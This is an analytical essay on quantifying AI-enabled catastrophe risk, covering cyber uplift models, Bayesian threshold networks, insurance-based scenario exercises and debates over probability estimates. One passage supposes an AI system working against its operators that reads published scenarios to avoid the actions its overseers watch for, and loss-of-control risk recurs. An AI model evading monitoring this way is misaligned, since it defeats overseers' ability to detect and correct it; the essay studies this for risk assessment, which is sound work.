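The models also assume that attackers can get full use of the AI system, with no effective safeguards. SaferAI justifies this by noting that people still get around safeguards easily, and suggests adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. For example, if safeguards prevented three quarters of the extra $21.7 million, the uplift would be $5.4 million.

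### Nine cyber models

SaferAI applied the method to nine scenarios and compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best AI available in October 2025, which had solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 percent of the BountyBench tasks. The other was a hypothetical system that could reliably solve everything in both. The attackers in the scenarios range from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states), on a scale from the research organization RAND.

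| Scenario | Attackers | Expected loss with the best AI of October 2025, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Higher, with the largest uplift of the nine |
| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing and selling access to networks | OC2 | Higher |
| Flooding websites with traffic | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | OC3 | Lower |
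| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage | OC5 | Lower |

Estimated losses were higher still with the hypothetical system. For sabotage of large sites, the written reason was that the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with the most sophisticated part of the attack, whereas a system that solved every benchmark task probably could.

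No single factor was the main driver in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attacks bring more risk of arrest and need more infrastructure. AI tended to help attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this varied widely. Skilled attackers didn't consistently gain more or less from AI than amateurs.

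SaferAI modeled ransomware and sabotage against small and large targets to see whether AI would help attackers move up to larger ones. The ransomware models showed no clear sign of this. In the sabotage models, the number of attackers targeting large sites grew more than the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large sites grew less.

The two decreases in the table need explaining, since attackers can decline to use a tool that doesn't help. Human experts estimated the uplift only for ransomware against small companies. Language models playing experts estimated it for the other eight scenarios, and their stated rationale was that the AI of 2025 could slow down skilled attackers or mislead them. But part of the decrease arose because the simulated experts often replaced the wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. The damage estimate from before had a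 most likely value of $0.5 million and an average of $1 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $0.6 million but narrows the range to between $0.3 and $1.2 million, the average falls to $0.65 million. The estimated loss then drops by about a third, even though the estimate for the typical attack went up. The decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders spies, and the same effect may have hidden some of the uplift in other scenarios.

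The ransomware model for small companies is the only one where human and simulated estimates can be compared. Nine of the 43 security experts whom SaferAI approached took part. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the gap in total uplift could exceed a factor of ten. Halving all three, for example, would reduce the total to an eighth. Simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a system that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense when that system can also solve all the easier ones.

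The human experts were very uncertain. They disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. In the simulation, the average loss based on their estimates was above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high estimates determined the average. Across all nine models, uncertainty almost always grew with AI capability. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so better data on one factor would not narrow the results much.

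Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are this poor. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions, but argues that publishing them still helps because critics can point to the estimate they dispute. It also says the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which defenses to strengthen first. The argument about critics is sound, but the comparisons deserve more caution because even the direction of the effect is uncertain in two of the nine scenarios.

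### When AI systems exhaust the benchmarks

Murray and colleagues require a benchmark on which the best AI systems score well below the maximum, because scores near the maximum wouldn't show which system is better. Cybench met this requirement in 2025, but the best score rose from about 20 percent in February to 55 percent by October. At that rate, AI systems would have solved the remaining tasks by around August 2026, so the strongest current systems can probably solve all or nearly all of them. Two low scores on BountyBench, 5 and 12.5 percent, are too little data for a similar projection.

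The curve that links scores to risk gives the same estimate for an AI system that barely solves the hardest task and for one that is far more capable. For the more capable system, that estimate is at best a lower bound. Once a system solves the hardest task, the relevant estimates are therefore those for the hypothetical system, at least for factors tied to Cybench. Human experts were also least certain about these estimates.

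Moving to a harder benchmark means asking the experts again, and just one of the models, for ransomware against small companies, needs about 50 estimates from each expert, in two rounds. The new estimates could be compared with the old ones only if some AI systems had scores on both benchmarks. SaferAI is working on adding other indicators, including cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI system tries to break into. These are closer to real attacks and can be made larger as AI improves, but experts would still have to judge how well success in a simulated network predicts success in a real one.

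### Bayesian networks for judging thresholds

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when an AI system needs stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these thresholds for using vague terms such as "meaningful" help and for treating capability as yes-or-no. A few developers have set numerical thresholds. The start-up Magic chose a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and an early OpenAI framework used a doubling of an attacker's productivity, though OpenAI later dropped that threshold.

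Many developers also compare a new AI system with existing AI systems instead of with attackers who have no AI. If each new system raises the risk by 20 percent over the last, no single increase looks alarming, but after five systems the risk is about 2.5 times the original level. SaferAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline.

Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the probability that risk has crossed a threshold, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion in yearly phishing losses, and there are two causes. There is a 30 percent chance that AI writes expert-level fraudulent e-mail and a 50 percent chance that companies have strong mail filters. The table for crossing the threshold might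 be:

| | Strong filters | Weak filters |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level e-mail | 20% | 60% |
| Lower-quality e-mail | 5% | 15% |

The chance of crossing the threshold is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%, or 19 percent. A new test then rates the AI's e-mail as expert-level. The test gives this result 90 percent of the time when the e-mail is expert-level and 20 percent of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the e-mail is expert-level rises from 30 to 66 percent, which raises the chance of crossing the threshold to 30 percent. If the developer had agreed to delay release at 25 percent, the test result would trigger the delay. The network shows how far each new piece of evidence moves the estimate toward that limit, but someone still has to choose the $1 billion threshold and the 25 percent limit.

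The network can also be used to reason backward from an outcome to the conditions behind it. If losses exceed $1 billion, the chance that AI was writing expert-level e-mail rises to 63 percent. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones built to estimate total losses, and they can't be used to answer most questions of this kind. They follow a particular attack step by step, so they are better for showing which step to defend, whereas a network built around a threshold can include filters, attackers' skill and other conditions that affect many attacks at once.

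The tables that allow this flexibility grow quickly with the number of causes. A node with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, one with five needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. If each of the ten causes has three possible states, there are 59,049 combinations, more than any panel of experts could estimate. Modelers can shrink a table by assuming that each cause acts independently, so that ten causes need only ten probabilities plus one for causes left out of the model, but this brings back the independence assumption that the network was meant to avoid.

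Jackson and colleagues would fill in the tables by combining data with expert opinion. Each opinion would count as a number of imaginary observations, with more for a more confident expert. This is the same idea as the 42 attempts behind the Beta distribution above. Weighting by confidence gives overconfident experts more influence unless someone tests their accuracy, as Cooke's method does.

A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop, meaning a path of arrows that leads from a variable back to itself. But the profit from attacks attracts attackers, attacks lead companies to buy better defenses, and better defenses reduce that profit. A modeler can get around this by copying each variable for each period, so that attacks in 2027 affect defenses in 2028, which affect attacks in 2029. Modeling three years this way takes three times as many nodes as modeling one, and the modeler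 must also estimate how quickly each side reacts.

Jackson and colleagues' later *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considers two other options: simulating individual attackers and defenders responding to each other, or keeping the model static and rebuilding it often. Rebuilding is simpler and seems better for now, since nobody has good data on how quickly attackers and defenders react. But it depends on steady funding and staff, and workshop participants doubted that risk modelers have enough of either to keep up.

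## Separating the scenario writers from the people who estimate the losses

SaferAI's analysts chose the scenarios, broke them into steps and briefed the experts who supplied the numbers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing this work between two groups. One would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, would estimate how often each catastrophe would happen and what it would cost. The groups would repeat the exercise indefinitely, adding events they had not previously considered. Carpenter and colleagues hope this will counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse than the worst event on record can happen. They base their proposal on an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism.

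### The terrorism insurance exercise

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers generally stopped covering terrorism. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, they thought the risk of loss was unacceptably high for the premiums they charged. Many of those that still offered cover raised their prices substantially (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In 2002 Congress created a program under which insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses and the government shares very large losses. In 2025, an insurer would have paid losses up to 20 percent of its premiums plus 20 percent of anything above that, and the government would have paid the rest.

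The U.S. Treasury Department sends insurers a yearly questionnaire, known as a data call, to find out what a terrorist attack might cost. Since 2017 the questionnaire has included an imaginary attack, which changes each year according to the Federal Register (2026). The Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes an attack on a group of data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, combined with a cyber attack that disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the time and place, how badly nearby buildings are damaged, what share of workers die, and how quickly the cloud service returns over the following week. Each insurer works out what it would owe under its own policies, and how much its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government would pay.

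The U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts insurers' losses at about $14.6 billion for Ashburn, compared with $1.5 billion for an attack in Newark the year before. Almost nine-tenths of the Ashburn losses come from the cloud outage, so an analyst who thought mainly about the damaged buildings would have missed most of the cost.

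The form has no question about how likely the attack is. The Treasury estimates frequencies with a separate modeling tool, which simulates cyber attacks thousands of times. For ransomware that spreads through a common operating system, the tool's average loss for 61 insurers is $239 million a year. That average combines many years without losses and very rare disasters, including a one-in-a-thousand-year loss of $49 billion. The data call is therefore a precedent for only half of what Carpenter and colleagues want. Insurers can evidently estimate the damage from an attack that has never happened, but in this exercise they did not estimate how often to expect one.

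### One round of dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues call the scenario writers the Agency, which could be a government office, a non-profit or an insurer, and the underwriters the Community. A round goes as follows:

1. The Agency writes one narrative of a catastrophe.
2. The Community estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the Community updates its estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
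4. The Agency combines the two sets of estimates into one figure, the process-knowable risk estimate.
5. The Agency publishes the narrative and the estimates, then starts again.

Each narrative must name the people, AI systems and natural forces involved and describe what each does, in order, without skipping any relevant step. It should also include a turning point, an action without which the catastrophe would not have happened. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a poison and then spreads it on a subway. One turning point is the AI system's answer to his question. The paper calls this a bioweapon, although the poison is a chemical and can't spread from person to person like an infection. An underwriter would need to know whether the weapon is chemical or biological before estimating a loss.

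### The expected loss

The model divides catastrophes into observed events, imagined events, and unlisted events, which nobody has observed or imagined. Writing a narrative about an unlisted event moves it to the imagined group, and if the event later happens, it moves to the observed group. The model assumes that nobody forgets an event once it is on the list.

Losses follow what insurers call a compound Poisson process. Catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and the time since the last one doesn't affect the chance of another. Each causes a random loss, with an average of ξ (xi), so the average loss per year is λ × ξ. The full model also includes small, continuous losses, but speculation doesn't change what anyone knows about those.

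Suppose two observed catastrophes in 20 years cost $5 billion each on average, and underwriters expect an imagined one, costing $50 billion, once in 50 years:

- observed: 0.1 × $5 billion = $0.5 billion a year
- imagined: 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion a year
- process-knowable risk estimate: $1.5 billion a year

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does not speculate systematically but notices each imagined risk with probability π. On average, her estimate differs from the process's by (π − 1) × λ × ξ. If π is 0.3 and λ × ξ is $1 billion a year, her estimate is $0.7 billion a year lower. The gap shrinks if she gets better at noticing risks, for instance because other people publish scenarios, so they expect formal speculation to help most in its early rounds.

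### Whose error the formula measures

Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall the analyst's bias, but they measure it against the process's own estimate. Whether the process is closer to the truth depends on the underwriters. In the table, the true frequency is always 0.02 and the loss is always $50 billion, so the true expected loss from the imagined risk is $1 billion a year.

| Underwriters' frequency | Process's estimate | Process's error | Other analyst's average estimate | Other analyst's error |
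|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | $0.1 billion | −$0.9 billion | $0.03 billion | −$0.97 billion |
| 0.02 | $1 billion | None | $0.3 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| 0.03 | $1.5 billion | +$0.5 billion | $0.45 billion | −$0.55 billion |
| 0.2 | $10 billion | +$9 billion | $3 billion | +$2 billion |

The process is more accurate than the other analyst when the underwriters' frequency estimate is correct or too low. When they overstate the frequency tenfold, the process is off by $9 billion and the analyst by only $2 billion, because she overlooks most of the inflated figure. The two are equally wrong when the underwriters overstate the frequency by a factor of 2 / (1 + π), which is about 1.54 here. Experts' estimates in this field can differ a hundredfold, so an error of that size is small.

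The paper argues that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios, but the last row of the table is a counterexample. Carpenter and colleagues allow for underwriters' mistakes, but their formula for random errors covers only the size of the loss and assumes that the errors average zero. In a separate discussion of overanxious estimates, they consider exaggerated frequencies and accept that an analyst who doesn't speculate may avoid them. Someone who worries much more about underestimating a catastrophe than about overestimating it might still prefer the process, though not because it is more accurate.

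### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Overlapping narratives can make the total too high. Suppose the underwriters expect AI-assisted attacks to disable a cloud provider 0.02 times a year, at a cost of $50 billion each time. In a later round, they read a narrative in which criminals do this with AI-written malware, and they estimate 0.015 such attacks a year at the same cost. Adding the two estimates gives an expected loss of $1.75 billion a year, but the first estimate already includes the malware attacks, so the right total is still $1 billion.

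The paper's formulas for repeated rounds on one risk first add the rounds and then, a few lines later, divide by their number. Adding is right if the narratives describe separate events, and averaging if they are repeated estimates of the same event. Here the average, $0.88 billion, is also wrong. According to a footnote, categories must not overlap if analysts are to add them up, but no step in a round includes a check for overlap.

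Very specific scenarios cause a related problem. The Treasury gives the attacks in its scenarios a date and a place, which does no harm when insurers only have to estimate the damage. But an attack at that exact place and date will almost certainly never happen. Underwriters who must also estimate a frequency therefore have to decide for themselves which wider class of attacks the scenario represents, and two underwriters may choose differently.

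The Agency could avoid much of this by defining the class itself, for example as any attack that disables a large cloud provider for at least a day, and using the story as one illustration. The underwriters would then have to estimate the average loss for the class. If the average is $10 billion and the story describes an unusually bad case costing $50 billion, multiplying the frequency of the class by the loss in the story overstates the risk fivefold.

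### The variance formulas

The average doesn't show how much losses vary from year to year. For a compound Poisson process, the variance of the yearly loss is λ × (σ² + ξ²), where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of a single loss. If losses follow an exponential distribution, one of the paper's examples, σ equals ξ. If both are $50 billion and λ is 0.02, the variance is 0.02 × (2,500 + 2,500) = 100, so the standard deviation, its square root, is $10 billion a year. This is ten times the average yearly loss because about 98 years out of 100 have no loss at all.

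The analyst who notices 30 percent of the risk calculates a variance of only 30. She therefore underestimates both the average loss and how far a bad year can depart from it. The paper's general result for this gap, (π − 1) × λ × (σ² + ξ²), agrees with the standard formula and gives −70. Several other formulas in the December 2025 version don't:

- One uses ξ where it needs ξ². This gives 51 here instead of 100, and converting the losses from billions to millions changes the answer by more than the conversion should, because the formula adds dollars to squared dollars.
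- Another makes the missing variance proportional to π instead of 1 − π, so an analyst who notices everything would miss the most.
- A third squares λ, which at a rate of 0.02 makes the affected terms 50 times too small.
- The proof of the general result gives the less observant analyst a weight of 1 − π instead of π, or a variance of 70 instead of 30.

These look like slips in writing, and the argument about the average loss doesn't depend on them. The formula for noisy underwriters is a more serious problem. Suppose random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates also have a standard deviation of $50 billion. The formula in the main text subtracts another 50 from the −70, which widens the gap to 120. The paper measures the value of speculation by the size of this gap, so less precise underwriters would make the exercise look more valuable. Carpenter and colleagues sensibly say that noise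 should reduce the benefit, and a version of the formula in their appendix does reduce the gap, to 35.

### Why the writers should not estimate

Someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe scenario convincing will struggle to judge how likely it is, and the details that help readers picture it can make an improbable scenario seem more probable. Underwriters who receive the finished scenario from strangers are not attached to it and can give it a frequency close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues consider this separation critical, especially for scenarios about the end of the world.

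They imagine a regulator with a "red line", a level of expected loss at which it would ban or delay AI. This might be $20 billion a year. Suppose an anxious Agency writes a story in which AI causes $5 trillion of damage. If the underwriters give it the same frequency as the cloud attack, 0.02 a year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year and the regulator acts. If they estimate that it would happen once in 10,000 years, the expected loss is $0.5 billion a year, which is below the red line, so the story alone doesn't lead the regulator to act.

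When the Agency averages its rounds, a single inflated estimate also counts for less the more rounds there are. If the first round estimates $1 billion and the second $100 billion, the average is $50.5 billion, well over the threshold. If the $100 billion estimate comes after nine rounds at $1 billion, the average is $10.9 billion. But averaging reduces the effect of a high estimate just as much when the estimate is correct.

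The model assumes, without explanation, that underwriters become more skeptical as stories get more extreme. Its condition for when this skepticism helps requires a negative number to exceed a positive one, so the comparison was presumably meant to use the negative number's absolute value. Underwriters read the same news as everyone else, and if they were as anxious as the scenario writers, they would pass the inflated estimate on. Their errors may also be correlated, in which case adding more underwriters helps little.

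*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that underwriting keeps the least plausible catastrophes from getting too much attention. The Treasury's exercise can't show whether this is true, because insurers answering the data call have nowhere to write that a scenario is implausible. The exercise also only partly separates writing scenarios from estimating losses, since the Treasury decides how much of each building the attack destroys and how long the cloud outage lasts. Similarly, if the writer of an AI scenario specifies that a rogue system spreads to a million computers before anyone notices, the writer has already determined most of the loss the underwriter is supposed to estimate.

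Complete separation would also have a drawback, because an underwriter who finds an impossible step in a scenario should be able to tell the writer. Carpenter and colleagues want the two sides to refine each other's work over time, but their model doesn't include this refinement. The Agency could allow written questions about facts but have the writers keep their opinions about likelihood to themselves.

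### Several risks at once, told in detail

The paper also recommends working on several categories of risk in parallel. The less observant analyst's underestimates add up across categories, and the largest may come from a risk that few people think about. Suppose cyber attacks and loss of control each have an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and analysts notice 80 percent of the loss from cyber attacks but only 10 percent of the loss from loss of control. They then underestimate the losses by $0.2 billion and $0.9 billion, so another scenario about loss of control is more useful than another about cyber attacks. Analysts may also learn less from each additional scenario of the same kind.

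Average losses can be added together whether or not the risks are connected, but variances can be added only if the risks are uncorrelated. If two risks each have a standard deviation of $10 billion a year, the standard deviation of their sum is about $14 billion if they are independent and $20 billion if they always occur together. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that damage to power grids and transport could spread to financial markets. Studying the categories separately therefore gives the right average but could badly underestimate losses in the worst years.

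They also want "thick" narratives, rich in causes and possible countermeasures. In their model, a more detailed story reduces the noise in underwriters' loss estimates but doesn't change the average. In the formula, the noise falls with every added event and eventually drops below zero, so it can't show how much detail is enough. Their better argument for detail is that it shows where someone could intervene, as in the earlier example of the DNA order.

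### Mitigation and the decision to stop

For the poisoning scenario, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that governments or AI companies watch for people asking AI systems dangerous questions. If someone asks one, the security services could check laboratories for the materials and consider warning passengers. The underwriters could then estimate the loss again with these measures in place, and the difference between the two estimates is the benefit of mitigation.

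A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and prevents half of the $1 billion expected annual loss from a cloud attack is worth buying. But if the underwriters have overstated the frequency of attacks tenfold, it saves only $50 million a year, half its cost. According to the 2026 essay, the benefits of such exercises would be massive even with noisy damage estimates. This is plausible for cheap countermeasures, such as the hospital's tested backups.

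Under the paper's stopping rule, the Agency weighs the cost of another round against three benefits: better estimates, better mitigation, and the value of keeping options open. Suppose a round costs $5 million and would correct a $0.7 billion shortfall, and the government values each dollar of corrected error at one cent. The correction is worth $7 million, so the Agency should continue. If the Agency expects the next risk to be a fifth as large, the correction is worth $1.4 million, and it should stop unless the other benefits make up the difference. The exercise may never end if new kinds of risk keep appearing.

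To apply the rule, the Agency has to guess the size of a risk that nobody has yet imagined, which it can't know. The rule also has the same problem as the bias formula. If the underwriters overstate the smaller risk tenfold, the correction appears to be worth $14 million and the Agency carries on, so inflated estimates would justify the Agency's own budget. Stopping is also risky because closing an established institute could mean losing its expertise for good, as Carpenter and colleagues note.

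### Attackers and AI systems that read the scenarios

The authors acknowledge several other limits, including that real catastrophes may come in clusters, for example when criminals discover a new technique and use it repeatedly. If catastrophes occur independently at an average rate of 0.02 a year, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 1 in 5,000. If each first catastrophe has an even chance of setting off another within the year, that chance rises to about 1 in 100. The authors say their main conclusion still holds when catastrophes are connected in this way. This is true of the claim that overlooked risks make the average too low, but a government planning for the worst year would need a different model.

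Publishing the narratives could also help criminals, and an AI system working against its operators might use them to avoid actions the operators are prepared to detect and choose something nobody has imagined. In that case, the risk from the listed scenarios would fall while the risk from unlisted ones rose, and the published estimate would reflect only the fall. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but outsiders could not then check the estimates for those scenarios.

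Underwriters also can't correct the scenario writers' preference for dramatic events or familiar fields, because they see only the stories that reach them. More varied writing teams and audits of how the Agency chooses its stories would help.

### What insurers can estimate about AI

The 2026 essay proposes that the US government run a data call for AI catastrophes. The terrorism program costs $4 to $7 million a year, and over 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. The essay cites Federal Register estimates suggesting that more than 700 companies took part in 2017, whereas 57 joined the Lloyd's insurance market's disaster exercises in 2023. It attributes the difference to the government's power to compel answers.

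They concede that an AI catastrophe could be far larger than a terrorist attack and could set off others, but they reply that much of the damage would be of familiar kinds, whatever part AI played in causing it. I find this convincing for a cloud outage, since lost business costs the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. It is less convincing for loss of control, where the size of the damage depends on what the AI system does next, and insurers have no claims records for that.

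The paper also points out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001 and that the market for terrorism insurance is now thriving. But that market still relies on the federal program, which Congress created as a temporary measure and has extended four times. The program expires at the end of 2027, and bills in both houses would extend it to 2034. Its record shows that insurers will sell cover when the government shares the largest losses, but it is weaker evidence that they have learned to judge how often attacks will happen.

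The loss figures cover only part of the harm. In the data call, insurers report what their policies would pay, and the Ashburn scenario excludes legal liability and fines. The Treasury's report cites estimates that the 2017 WannaCry ransomware caused $4 billion in economic losses, of which insurers covered $60 million, or 1.5 percent. In an epidemic, most of the harm would also fall outside commercial policies. An AI data call would have to cover total damage, which insurers can't estimate from their own contracts.

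Insurers' behavior is another possible source of evidence. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats missing data on the frequency and size of AI losses as the first problem to fix. One reader replied to the 2026 essay that insurers had already refused to underwrite the risk, because nobody can insure what they can't quantify. Insurers responding to a data call would only have to give an estimate, not sell cover, but the objection that the risk can't be quantified does apply to the frequencies that dark speculation requires.

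An insurer may also refuse coverage when it thinks a loss is unlikely. FDD (2026), another think tank, argues that cyber insurers can't spread their risk because most companies depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected loss is $10 million. If the customers' losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $20 million. If the customers all depend on one AI system that fails once in a hundred years, the insurer loses nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the system fails. The insurer might refuse to cover them in the second case even if it agrees with the 1 percent estimate.

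An AI version of the exercise should therefore divide the underwriters' job as well. Insurers are well placed to estimate property damage and lost business once they know from the scenario what breaks and for how long. The Agency would do better to get frequency estimates from a panel of security specialists, biologists and forecasters, and to check the panel's calibration with test questions where suitable ones exist. The panel and the insurers should work on the same defined class of events, or the Agency will multiply the frequency of one class by the cost of a different one.

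## Reporting risk without a single probability

In the hospital example, three experts put the chance of the attack at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, and the $1 million backup network is worth buying if the chance is above 2 percent. An analyst who reports only the arithmetic mean, 3.7 percent, gives the managers a clear answer but doesn't tell them that two of the three experts would advise against buying. For the largest AI risks, some critics think policymakers shouldn't rely on a single probability at all.

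### The case against point probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments can't justify burdensome restrictions with a number nobody can explain. They consider three ways a forecaster could defend a probability to a skeptic, and think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

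Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class, but extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but that estimate would apply only to today's technology.

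A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Researchers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they can extrapolate from data on thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. They have no comparable theory of technological progress or government.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. That figure assumes that the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, including about 1,000 on events with a true probability below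 1 percent. Nobody could collect even that many for catastrophes, so the objection still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that having a reference class is a matter of degree. Their argument is therefore weaker against estimates for ransomware attacks on hospitals, which have a long record even if AI-assisted ones are new.

### Deciding without a stated number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it, and in deciding it judges the risk implicitly, as the hospital managers did. A doctoral researcher who commented on Marcus's newsletter would start by finding the probability at which a particular decision would change. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so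 unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable political principle for deciding who bears the consequences of a mistake, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

Another reader of the essay asked what the probability assumes about people's efforts to prevent the disaster. An asteroid is less likely to destroy civilization if people would deflect it, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection program because the chance is low. An analyst can state which safeguards an estimate assumes, for example by giving the chance of a successful attack if the hospital keeps its present backups. The reader saw no clear "no prevention" case for AI, since companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them, but went too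 far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

Analysts who avoid numbers usually describe risk in words, which people interpret very differently. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

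Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when their definitions are published. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90 percent and "unlikely" for at most 33 percent. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from its reports to people in 24 countries, who generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

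Readers can also misjudge plain numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. But a critic can challenge her 15 percent, and nobody would have noticed the disagreement if she had said "unlikely". Similarly, the hospital's three experts could all sign a report that calls the attack unlikely, even if their estimates differ.

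### Intervals, Belief and Plausibility

The simplest alternative to a single number is an interval, which for the hospital attack would be 0.1 to 10 percent. At a loss of $50 million, the expected loss is between $50,000 and $5 million. Whichever expert is right, a safeguard that would prevent the whole loss is worth buying if it costs less than $50,000 and not worth buying if it costs more than $5 million. The $1 million network falls in between, so the managers can see that the decision depends on which expert they trust. The interval doesn't indicate where in the range the true probability is likely to be, and a fourth expert might well give a figure outside it.

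Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants analysts to go further and separate randomness from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. But your "Belief" in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6, because you know of only one star on six sides. Its "Plausibility", meaning what remains after removing the evidence against it, is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank.

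An expert's view of a catastrophe then consists of evidence for it, evidence against it, and ignorance, which together make 100 percent. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against, leaving ignorance out. The hospital's experts might have the following views:

| Expert's probability | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
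|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99% | 99.1% |

All three see equally little evidence that the attack will happen. They disagree a hundredfold because they see different amounts of evidence against it, which a single probability would not show. Lohn shows that the same could be true of the skeptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, though he thinks their written reasons also point to different levels of Belief.

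Another common way to get a probability is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, which turns the middle expert's 1 percent into 45 percent. The difference matters when someone has to act on these figures, because 1 percent is below the managers' 2 percent threshold and 45 percent is far above it.

Combining experts' estimates is just as sensitive to the analyst's choices. Suppose two independent experts answer 1 and 10 percent. If the analyst treats the remaining 99 and 90 percent as ignorance, the combined Belief is 10.9 percent and the Plausibility is 100 percent. If the analyst treats the remainders as evidence against the attack, the Belief is 0.1 percent under both Dempster's and Yager's rules. The Plausibility is also 0.1 percent under Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict between the experts, but 10.9 percent under Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as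 ignorance. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends a third method that works more like averaging.

Lohn concedes that the choice of rule can produce strange results, that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability, and that analysts have had much more practice at estimating probabilities. A scenario nobody has studied also gets a Plausibility of 100 percent, so ranking risks by Plausibility would put the least studied ones first. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

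### Bands, matrices and confidence scales

Bands suit estimates that are accurate only to within a factor of ten. Using the arithmetic mean, the hospital attack might fall in the bands for a likelihood of 1 to 10 percent and damage of $10 million to $100 million. These bands reflect the precision of the estimates, but the expected loss could be anything from $100,000 to $10 million. They also don't show whether to make the purchase, because the 2 percent threshold lies inside the likelihood band. An analyst who knew about the decision in advance could set the edge of a band at 2 percent.

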